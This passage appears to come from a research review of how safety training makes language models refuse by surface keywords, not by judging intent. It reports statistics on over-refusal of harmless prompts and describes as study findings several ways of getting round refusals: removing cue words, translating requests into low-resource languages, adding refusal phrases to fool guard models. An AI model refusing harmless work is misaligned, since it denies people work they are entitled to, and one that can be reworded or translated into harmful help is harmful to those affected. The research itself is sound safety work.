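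A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers shuffled the words of each prompt, destroying its meaning but keeping its vocabulary, and used WildGuard's score on the shuffled version to estimate how much the words alone contributed. Subtracting the full contribution of the harmful-type words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because WildGuard had relied on those words to detect some harmful prompts and missed them after the subtraction.

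Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, point out that piling up words may change what a prompt means or add real evidence of harm. For guard models that judge responses, they designed a cleaner test that keeps the prompt and the harmful response the same and varies only whether the response also contains a short refusal phrase. At least one of three such phrases changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of 282 harmful responses. Three control sentences did so on only 0.7%. WildGuard had flagged only 67.4% of the responses before the phrases were added, so the phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

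WildGuard's training data explain this well. They contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". Two guard models trained on more varied safe responses were barely more sensitive to the refusal phrases than to the control sentences (5.6% vs. 5.3% for one model and 4.9% vs. 3.6% for the other). This fits the view that content matters most, although the guard models also differ in other ways.

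Training against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) seems to produce both missed attacks and false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that defended models missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and wrongly flagged 25% to 71% of harmless content. Guard models and injection defenses do a different job from chat models, so these studies don't measure how often chat models refuse based on words. They do make it more plausible that fine-tuning on labeled safety data teaches models to rely on surface cues.

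### Harmful requests without alarming words

Many standard tests of harmful requests reveal little about how models handle harmful requests that lack obvious cue words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that they repeatedly use overt phrases about stealing information, committing a named crime or avoiding getting caught. They argue that even an unskilled criminal would rarely write so bluntly.

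The prompts also repeat one another. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% are almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts (roughly 57) are unique, compared with about 94% of an equally large sample of school arithmetic problems. Duplication is much lower in HarmBench, where 16% of prompts are duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its arithmetic sample.

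A low harmful response rate on AdvBench is therefore mostly evidence that a model refuses blatant requests, and the benchmark's 520 prompts amount to far fewer independent cases. This weakens the AdvBench part of Kumar and colleagues' evidence for easy-first training.

Golchin and Wetter report that, across ten models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3 Pro, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54% once the overt cues were gone. This is the most striking number in favor of refusal by keyword.

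Translation also changes the words of a request while keeping its meaning. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench, wrote a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure for each, and translated the pairs into 17 other languages. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate averaged about 8% in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. It averaged more than 70% in languages with less training data, and reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

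The low rate in the first group rules out a rule tied to English spelling, since a Chinese prompt shares no words with its English original. But a multilingual model may represent the words for "bomb" in several languages similarly, and a keyword rule tied to that shared concept would work in all of them. Translation keeps the alarming concepts in the request, so testing translated prompts can't distinguish a rule about concepts from a judgment of intent.

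Ifebi and colleagues also changed the script in which requests were written. Nearly all the requests then succeeded in some languages, and almost none did in others. The surface form of a request clearly affects refusal, but not as a list of alarming words would predict.

The leading models appear to do better in both respects. Anthropic's results cover Arabic, Hindi and Korean as well as English, but none of the languages on which Llama did worst. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the intent, and reports significant gains over earlier models. A model that responded only to alarming words in the latest message would do poorly on such a test, so success on it is better evidence that a model recognizes intent than any score on AdvBench.

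### Other reasons a reworded request gets an answer

Golchin and Wetter say their rewordings keep the harmful goal of each request, but the rewordings also change its context. A model might answer because the new context makes the request seem innocent. That would be a serious safety failure, but the model would have misjudged the intent rather than ignored it. Some of the increase from 3.86% to 87.54% could come from such mistakes. The study reports only the combined effect, so the change in words alone could account for anywhere from a modest part of the increase to most of it.

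In extreme cases, a request contains no sign of the user's intent. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 got usable pieces of an attack from requests that each fell within Anthropic's policy, without showing the model the target or the goal. Those requests would have given even a perfect judge of intent little evidence. Requests that did state the goal triggered the safeguards.

A model might also fail to understand the request. Ifebi and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes worked well in most languages but fell close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu, so Llama may have failed to refuse there because it didn't recognize the harm. The scoring makes this harder to determine, because any reply the automated judge didn't classify as a refusal counted as a successful attack.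 The researchers excluded very short replies and those in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misunderstood the request would still count.

In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes could still detect the harm even in conditions where the models often answered. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models recognized the harm but did not turn it into a refusal, which would mean that harm and refusal have separate internal signals. There is a snag, however. Each harmful prompt differs from its harmless counterpart in exactly the phrase that makes it harmful, so a probe could succeed by detecting that phrase. *The Illusion of Intent* shows how real this danger is. Probes that appeared to detect malicious intent perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, fell below 0.10 after the removal of the most predictive words. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above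 a random harmless one.)

A probe with no information left would score about 0.5, so the score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the prompts almost exactly backwards. The removal must have left or created some pattern that caused the reversal. The experiment is good evidence that the probes relied on words, but weaker evidence that the language models do, since a probe can pick up an easy cue that the model barely uses.

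Finally, the training data may have contained few harmful requests in the new form. Even without a keyword rule, a model can learn to judge intent in direct English requests and fail to do so in other forms. This explanation overlaps with the keyword one, because a model that never saw harmful requests without alarming words also had no reason to give up a keyword rule. Adding an alarming word to a harmless request in the unfamiliar form could distinguish the two. The word should make a model with a keyword rule refuse, but should make little difference if the unfamiliar form stops the model from refusing.

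### What a clean test would hold fixed

XSTest varies harm while most of the wording stays the same. The tests with reworded requests vary the wording while the harm is meant to stay the same. To separate the two influences, researchers need all four combinations for the same underlying request, as in the four-prompt table. Let $R_{wh}$ be the refusal rate for prompts with alarming words ($w=1$) or without them ($w=0$), and with harmful intent ($h=1$) or without it ($h=0$). The average effects of words and of intent are then

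$$W = \tfrac12\big[(R_{11}-R_{01})+(R_{10}-R_{00})\big], \qquad H = \tfrac12\big[(R_{11}-R_{10})+(R_{01}-R_{00})\big]$$

A pure keyword rule has a word effect of $W = 1$ and an intent effect of $H = 0$, while a rule based only on intent has $W = 0$ and $H = 1$. After training on blatant prompts alone, the two-weight model from earlier has a word effect of 0.95 and an intent effect of 0.04. After about eight steps on conflicting prompts, both are 0.46. AdvBench measures only $R_{11}$, and XSTest adds $R_{10}$, so neither is enough to calculate both effects.

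The four versions must have the same context, apparent purpose, sentence form, length and language, or the researchers will mistake the effect of something else for an effect of the words. Sentence form matters more than one might expect, since WildGuard learned to associate questions with safety. People who don't know how the researchers wrote the prompts should confirm that both harmful versions are equally harmful. The researchers also need to check that the model understands each version, for example by asking it to restate the request.

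Choosing the words is harder because a researcher's list of alarming words may miss the ones a model learned. Xue and colleagues, for example, found refusal triggers in phrases like "Can you help me". Where the training data are public, researchers can use a score like LMI to build the list. Work in this direction has begun. *The Illusion of Intent* introduces pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) separates harmful intent from alarming words in its account of a prompt. Feng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the ideal because it changes one phrase and includes control sentences, but it tests guard models that judge responses.

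Running even a perfect version of this test on a finished model would not show when the fault arose. If $W$ were 0.5, the model could have learned a strong keyword rule in the first few hundred steps and only partly unlearned it, learned the rule gradually from shuffled data, or learned it near the end from a batch of similarly worded refusals. Measurements in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggest that some of the association could date from before refusal training.

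The order of training may not explain all refusals of harmless prompts. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's rate of such refusals from 38% to 14% without changing the model's weights. All of these results compare finished models or different inputs to the same model, and none come from tracking a model through training.

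## What a model learns first during safety training

If a model learns to refuse by keyword before it learns to judge intent, early checkpoints (copies saved during training) should refuse harmful prompts and harmless ones with the same vocabulary at similar rates. *DeShortcut-Align* (September 2026), the most detailed account so far, tracks several measures of a model's behavior through reinforcement learning. It interprets the results as showing that the model first ties refusal to the format of the conversation, then to sensitive words, and then almost stops learning.

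### Three phases in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In this experiment, GPT-4o scored the answers. It gave high scores for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones helpfully, and zero for garbled answers. The models being trained were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

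Besides the average reward and over-refusal, the researchers tracked the template gap and the policy-gradient loss. The template gap is the difference between how often the model resists harmful prompts with the chat template and without it. The chat template is the fixed text that surrounds every user's message. It contains markers that show who is speaking and, in this case, instructions to think before answering. The policy-gradient loss is the part of the training loss that comes from the rewards. The researchers treat its size as a sign of how much the model is still learning from the rewards.

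| Steps | What the curves do | What the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Reward rises quickly, over-refusal rises, and the template gap widens | The model ties refusal to the chat template |
| 40–100 | Reward is near its maximum, the template gap narrows, and over-refusal keeps rising | The model shifts to refusing on sensitive words |
| After 100 | Reward levels off near 1.0, and the policy-gradient loss falls sharply | Little signal remains for learning intent |

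The claim that the model refuses by keyword is based on the second phase, when over-refusal keeps rising while the template gap shrinks. Something other than the template is probably causing that rise, and sensitive words are a plausible cause. But the curve doesn't show what triggered each refusal, and a model that had become more likely to refuse whole topics would produce the same curve. Over-refusal also rises in the first phase, when the model may already have been reacting to words.

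The template is an odd shortcut because it surrounds both harmful and harmless prompts, so the model can't use it to decide which ones to refuse. The gap might instead arise because a chat model without its template behaves more like a plain text predictor, which often complies. In Qwen3-4B, the gap was 13.8 points before safety training and 13.5 points after, but it grew in the two larger models.

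Over-refusal may rise even if the model learns no keyword rule. The paper describes no harmless training prompts except those its remedy adds. If the standard run had none, a model could earn full reward by refusing everything. The trained 7-billion-parameter model didn't refuse everything, since it still solved 91.8% of a set of mathematics problems, but without harmless prompts, nothing would have discouraged it from refusing whatever looked remotely sensitive.

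The researchers also did not vary the order of the data. They removed prompts that the starting model always or never handled correctly, so training did not open with very easy examples. If the phases are real, a model can learn a rule about words within a hundred steps. That would support the claim that the rule comes first, but it would also mean that easy-first order isn't needed to produce it.

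### Why the training signal runs out

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes $G$ answers to each prompt, and an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

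The model wrote four answers per prompt in this experiment. If three earn 1 and one earns 0, the advantages are 0.58 for each good answer and −1.73 for the bad one. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven gradient is then exactly zero, leaving only an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

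Suppose that rewards are all-or-nothing and that the model responds correctly to a prompt with probability $p$. The chance that a group provides no signal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, so for groups of four:

| Chance of a correct response | Share of groups with any signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 34.4% |
| 99% | 3.9% |

*COPO* (2025) points out that this loss of training signal gets worse as a model masters its easy prompts, much as in gradient starvation. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. Harder prompts, which the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, restore the signal because their rewards are mixed.

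However, the formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so the model learns as little from a prompt it almost always gets wrong as from one it almost always gets right. After training on blatant prompts, the two-weight model has only a 5% chance of responding correctly to the question about the relative and her house. In SFT, a prompt like this has a very large error signal. In GRPO, all four answers would be wrong 82% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them. The earlier argument that contradicting examples quickly override a keyword rule is therefore much weaker for GRPO, and the rule is more likely to become entrenched there than in SFT. Some training methods filter out groups with equal rewards, but this can't help with a prompt that the model always gets wrong.

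A vanishing signal is a credible explanation for the plateau, but the policy-gradient loss is a poor measure of the signal. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large.

*DeShortcut-Align* also sketches a theory, which it presents as intuition rather than a general theorem. A linear model predicts the response from an intent feature that varies a lot and a shortcut feature that barely varies. The shortcut has a less noisy gradient, so the model learns it first, and if every target is a refusal, the error soon disappears. But a feature that barely varies is present in nearly every prompt, so it could represent the template but not a word that appears in only some prompts. The theory therefore better explains how a model learns to refuse everything than how it learns to refuse by keyword.

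### Harmless prompts with the same vocabulary

A separate test on the finished model gives more direct evidence of how it responds to sensitive words. The researchers took 150 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful prompts written to get past a model's refusals. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless prompt that kept the same sensitive words.

To choose that vocabulary, they used a token sensitivity score. They start with a harmful prompt $X$ that the model refuses, hide one token $x_i$ to get $\tilde X^{(i)}$, and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes:

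$$\text{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde X^{(i)}, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid X, c, y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

Here $A$ is the set of token positions in the refusal, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $c$ is the model's written reasoning, which stays fixed. They average the score over three versions of the template and keep up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, but never more than half of the prompt.

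A high score shows that a token influences refusal, but it doesn't show that the token is a shortcut, because the words that make a request harmful should score high even in a model that judges intent perfectly. The score may also miss much of a word's influence, because the reasoning stays fixed when the word is hidden. If that reasoning already concludes that the request is harmful, hiding the word may barely change the refusal.

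After standard GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model avoided a harmful answer on 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but it also failed to fully answer 94.67% of the paired harmless prompts. In the clean test's notation, $R_{11}-R_{10}$ is about 0.04, whereas it would be 1 for a model that judged intent perfectly. This is some of the strongest evidence that safety training can leave a language model almost unable to distinguish harmful from harmless intent when a prompt uses sensitive vocabulary.

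The result may overstate how often the model refused, because the researchers also counted answers with unnecessary safety warnings as failures. They didn't include harmless prompts without the sensitive words, so general caution could account for part of the 94.67%. They also tested only the finished model, so the result doesn't show whether reacting to words was the first thing it learned. Repeating the test at steps 20, 40 and 100 would have checked this directly.

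### What the remedy changes

The remedy has two parts. One adds harmless partner prompts with helpful answers to the training data, which for the 7-billion-parameter model meant 220 of them alongside 400 harmful prompts. The other targets the template. It stops the model from attending to the template's tokens and trains it to give the same safe response anyway. In SFT, the loss for a harmful prompt becomes

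$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid X) + 0.5\,L_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid X_{\text{cf}})$$

where $X_{\text{cf}}$ is the prompt with the template hidden. The version for reinforcement learning applies the extra term only to answers that GPT-4o scored as clearly safe.

The table gives results for reinforcement learning. Over-refusal is the average over three sets of harmless prompts, and the harmful response rate is the average over three sets of harmful prompts.

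| Model | Measure | Before training | Standard GRPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Over-refusal | 1.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| | Harmful response rate | 53.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| | Template gap (points) | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Over-refusal | 3.0% | 42.3% | 20.3% |
| | Harmful response rate | 39.1% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| | Template gap (points) | −1.3 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
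| Qwen3-4B | Over-refusal | 12.3% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| | Harmful response rate | 29.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| | Template gap (points) | 13.8 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

The remedy cuts over-refusal by roughly half but leads to a few more harmful answers. In the paired test, the 7-billion-parameter model's failure rate on harmless prompts dropped from 94.67% to 32.67%, while its success on harmful ones barely changed (98.00%). GPT-4o wrote the test's harmless prompts by the same procedure as the training ones, so the test probably overstates the benefit. The model also resisted PAIR, an attack that rewords requests, at least as well as before.

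The partner prompts account for nearly all of the fall in over-refusal. With them alone, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 28.7%, compared with 70.0% for the template term alone. Which words the partner prompts shared with the harmful ones mattered less. In an SFT experiment, partners built around the most sensitive tokens cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%, and partners built around randomly chosen tokens from the same prompts cut it to 35.3%. The random version did more damage to safety, with a harmful response rate of 19.8% compared with 14.1%. These results fit the view that the content of the data matters most, but no version added harmless prompts unrelated to the harmful ones, which might also have helped.

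With the remedy, over-refusal stayed lower during training than in the standard run. The reward kept varying between about 0.85 and 0.95, so the training signal did not fade as it had in that run. But the template gap climbed to about 65 points during the first 40 steps, before the template term took effect in the second pass through the data. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the template once words became less useful. If so, contradicting one easy cue may lead a model to rely on another before it learns to respond to intent.

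### Simple patterns first in other networks

Other research makes it plausible that simple cues come first. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied a two-layer network that starts from random weights. Early in training, it behaves almost like a linear model, and the influence of each feature grows steadily. Their theorem implies that the ratio of the spurious feature's influence to the core feature's is approximately

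$$\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n_c}$$

where $\lVert v_s\rVert$ and $\lVert v_c\rVert$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, $n_c$ is the number of examples in a class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in that class and in the other one.

In the imaginary set of 1,000 prompts described earlier, the second factor is (475 − 25)/500, or 0.9. If the word and the intent are equally strong features, intent has slightly more influence. If the word is twice as strong, it has 3.6 times as much influence as intent. Training only on blatant prompts would raise the factor only from 0.9 to 1. On this account, the strength of the two features determines which one the model learns first, and the order of the data hardly matters.

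Yang and colleagues also proved that if the spurious feature is much less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature, the network soon relies almost entirely on the spurious feature for most examples. When they trained a network on colored digits, color almost completely determined its output until the second pass through the data.

The closest parallel in language is *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), because one of its models, BERT, had already learned from a large body of text. Lai, Zhang and colleagues wrote two versions of each reading question. The model could answer one version with a trick, such as picking the only date in the passage for a "when" question, but had to recognize a paraphrase to answer the other. BERT reached a score of 90% after about 250 training steps on the trick questions and about 350 on the paraphrase questions.

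When Lai and colleagues mixed questions that allowed a shortcut with questions that required understanding a paraphrase, models did better on the shortcut questions within a few hundred steps. The gap stayed wide when 90% of the training questions allowed the shortcut and narrowed a little when only 10% did, in one case from 0.27 to 0.24. Part of the gap must come from the paraphrase questions being harder. Still, the pattern matches the claim that models learn the shortcut first, and it appeared without an easy-first stage.

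Language models also learn simple statistics first when they train from scratch. According to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), their predictions first approach the raw frequencies of words and then move away from them. The models next learn the statistics of short word sequences. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts that the Pythia models' predictions match the statistics of two- and three-word sequences most closely around step 1,000. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models take longer to learn to predict tokens that require a longer context.

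Reblitz-Richardson (2026, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*) used linear probes to follow a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, through its first 36,000 training steps, long before any refusal training. By step 1,000, the probes could separate sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones. By about step 5,000, they could also separate sentences whose moral meaning depends on how mild words combine, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate someone. Reblitz-Richardson warns that these times partly reflect how easy the wording makes each test. Even so, a model probably starts refusal training with information about both individual words and their combinations, so the order it learned them in doesn't determine which it will use to refuse.

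### Refusal across checkpoints

Refusal comes partly from pretraining. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three models without safety training refused between 15.6% and 48.0% of the harmful prompts in one dataset. They then searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of units that can produce refusals without the rest of the model, and repeated the search as Llama-3-8B went through supervised fine-tuning. The overlap between circuits at consecutive checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints.

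This suggests that safety training changes refusal gradually, but it is hard to conclude more because independent searches at the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. The search also rewarded circuits for refusing harmful prompts but not for answering harmless ones. A circuit that refused everything would have passed, so the results don't show whether the model was following a rule about words or judging intent.

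*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo from different stages of training. The base version refused few of the harmful prompts tested, while the version released after SFT and every later version refused nearly all of them. The model's first refusal rule therefore probably formed during SFT, between two released checkpoints.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3 through 25 stages of pretraining and later training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. The refusal direction, along which the model's activations differ between refused and answered prompts, mostly formed after pretraining. Its cosine similarity to the closest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, a figure that had barely changed in the last part of pretraining.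 A model can therefore have a good representation of moral content before safety training and still learn a refusal rule that makes little use of it.

Lu and colleagues came closest to following contrast pairs through training. During SFT, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together, and early on the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes. Refusals would rise together at the start of training if the model were learning to refuse by keyword, but also if it first learned to refuse broadly and later became more selective.

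## Does later training on hard examples undo what was learned first?

Learning a keyword rule from blatant prompts could have three effects that last through later training on hard examples. The model might still refuse at the word "kill". It might still represent the word as a sign of harm but no longer act on it. Or the blatant stage might have made intent harder to learn, even if the keyword rule is gone. A model can have any of these problems without the others, and most experiments measure only one.

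### When early data does lasting harm

The most direct evidence of lasting harm concerns the ability to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, compared networks with two training histories. One network trains on the target data from the start, and the other trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data, with no reset of the weights, the optimizer or the learning rate in between. For a network with $N$ parameters, they define primacy sensitivity as

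$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the error or loss on the target data after $t$ steps, and the subscripts show what the network trained on first. A positive value means that the gap never closes. This is their measure of primacy bias, the lasting harm that early data does to later learning.

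The simplest experiments used small image classifiers. One group of networks spent 30,000 steps memorizing random labels for pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. The networks then trained for 120,000 steps, three quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random ones. Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended up clearly worse than equally narrow ones that had started with correct labels. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and nearly vanished in the widest ones.

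By the end, the networks had mostly forgotten the random labels they learned first, but the narrow networks still learned the real task less well. Harwani and Zheng suggest that narrow networks have to reuse the units they used for the early data, while wide ones can use others. In support of this, the most active units in the two phases overlapped less in wider networks. But when Harwani and Zheng counted only the very most active units, the overlap rose again in some of the largest networks.

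They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or other text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was three quarters English for every model. At all three sizes, the models that started with other text ended with a higher loss on English. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain the result.

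The amount of English might matter, however. The English-first models trained on English in 87.5% of their steps, and the others in only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng observe that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge, which would make the extra English matter less. But the comparison still varies the amount of English as well as its timing, so it doesn't test entrenchment.

Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. At each step, a batch from a fixed tenth of the English data has a 30% chance of replacing the scheduled batch. This lowered the English loss at every size, and the average loss over both kinds of text. It also raised the share of English steps from 37.5% to about 56%, so some of the benefit could again come from more training on English. The equivalent in refusal training would be to add some hard prompts to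 the blatant stage, so that the keyword rule never works perfectly.

One of Harwani and Zheng's further tests is closer to a staged curriculum because the second phase contained none of the earlier data. A 100-million-parameter model trained first on English and then only on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Exposure Therapy still helped with German and Finnish but made little difference for code and mathematics, which they say share more structure with English. Blatant and subtle harmful prompts have far more in common than English and code do, which suggests that early exposure to the subtle ones might matter little for this kind of damage.

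### Warm starts, critical periods and overtraining

Researchers saw similar effects in image classifiers years earlier. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto found that networks trained too long on blurred pictures never fully recover when they then train on sharp ones. They compared this to critical periods in animal development. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied warm starts, in which a network trains on part of a dataset and then continues on all of it. These networks often did worse on new pictures than networks trained on the full dataset from scratch, even though both fit their training data well.

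A warm start resembles an easy-first curriculum that gradually adds harder examples to the easy ones. It can do harm even if the first part of the data is a random sample, so the problem may be training too long on too little data, whether or not the early examples are easy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, tested an extreme version of this by using DPO to train two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama language model on mathematics. The first copy got one update per batch. The second trained 200 times on one small batch before training normally on the rest of the data, and it never caught up with the first in mathematics.

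This experiment shows that primacy bias can occur in fine-tuning, but it used an enormous amount of repetition. By contrast, in Kumar and colleagues' staged curriculum, the model sees each pair about five times on average, and the first stage has thousands of pairs. The primacy bias experiment also doesn't show how much repetition causes lasting damage.

Liu and colleagues' method counteracts the bias by periodically pulling the weights back toward where they started:

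$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

The technique, called shrink and perturb, comes from the research on warm starts. In the two-weight model, which starts at zero, setting $\alpha$ to one half after the blatant stage would halve both weights. The keyword would still count for more than intent, but the model would be less confident, so training on conflicting prompts would cancel its wrong answers in about five steps instead of eight.

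### Safety and knowledge tuning in both orders

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing the survival claim in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They trained three chat models to refuse two kinds of question. Knowledge tuning teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, such as those about things that don't exist. Safety tuning teaches it to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look unsafe. They tried each kind of tuning alone, one after the other in both orders, and both at once with the datasets shuffled together. The table shows how often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

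| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Shuffled together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Knowledge tuning more than doubled Llama's over-refusal, to 59.6%. Safety tuning then reduced it to 15.2%, about the same as in the shuffled run and only slightly higher than without knowledge tuning. Qwen shows the same pattern. So these models learned to refuse harmless prompts, and later examples that contradicted this habit removed it almost completely. Order mattered a great deal, mostly because the last stage had the greatest influence.

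Results from the opposite order suggest that the effects of the first stage can also persist. Safety tuning alone made Llama refuse fewer harmless prompts, yet safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning produced more refusals than knowledge tuning alone (74.8% compared with 59.6%). In this order, Llama also scored only 46.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.8% in the other order and 55.4% with shuffled data. Son and colleagues think that starting with safety tuning suppresses answers in general, before knowledge tuning can make refusal more selective. If so, an early stage can affect how broadly the model refuses later, even if over-refusal is low when that stage ends.

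These results are only indirect evidence about keywords. The early habit came from unanswerable questions, not blatant prompts, and XSTest doesn't test whether a model recognizes harm in plain wording. The AdvBench results are also hard to trust, because they put the original Llama's refusal rate at 21.4% on very blatant prompts, while the same model refused all of XSTest's harmful prompts. Gemma's results are hard to fit into either account because safety tuning alone barely reduced its over-refusal.

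### How easily later training erodes refusal

Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless, which would be unlikely if whatever a model learns first about refusal were hard to remove. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K's arithmetic problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though training on harmful data did more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that take spoken input on selected harmless recordings raised their attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

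Language models also tend to perform best on data they were trained on recently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, trained a 636-million-parameter model on eight batches of Wikipedia articles and varied the order of the batches. The model predicted text from later batches better than text from earlier ones. Batches similar to the test text also helped more when they came late. These results favor putting hard examples last and fit the modest advantage Kumar and colleagues found for a fixed easy-first order.

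But a model could stop refusing while keeping the feature that ties certain words to harm, so the erosion of refusal is weaker evidence against a lasting keyword rule than it seems. The audio study found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns the model's internal state into a refusal. This would explain why refusal is easy to lose and to restore.

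Hard refusal training also differs from arithmetic training because it keeps rewarding refusals, so the path from harm detection to refusal stays in use. To remove a keyword rule, later training has to change what triggers a refusal, but arithmetic problems only give the model practice at not refusing. The erosion of refusals shows that later training can easily change how often a model refuses, but not that it can easily make the model better at choosing which requests to refuse.

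Later training can also leave part of an earlier habit in place. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behavior from a narrow set of face images was then trained on harmless data. On one example prompt, its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55, but its answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. This single example shows only that recovery can be incomplete.

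Even when later training fully changes a model's behavior, its activations may keep a trace of the training order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of invented names for different entities, one set after another. The model's activations for test questions lined up in the order in which it had last trained on each set. This trace is harmless by itself, but it lasted through further training on mixed data.

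### Last-layer retraining

Research on spurious correlations offers a way to check whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the better feature. The last layer of a classifier takes the features computed by the earlier layers, gives each a weight, and adds them up to choose a label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a simple repair:

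1. Train the whole network normally on data that contains the spurious correlation.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and throw that layer away.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which the correlation is absent, with equal numbers of, say, waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.

If the repaired network does well on the exceptions, the frozen layers must already have contained the right feature, but the original network gave it too little weight.

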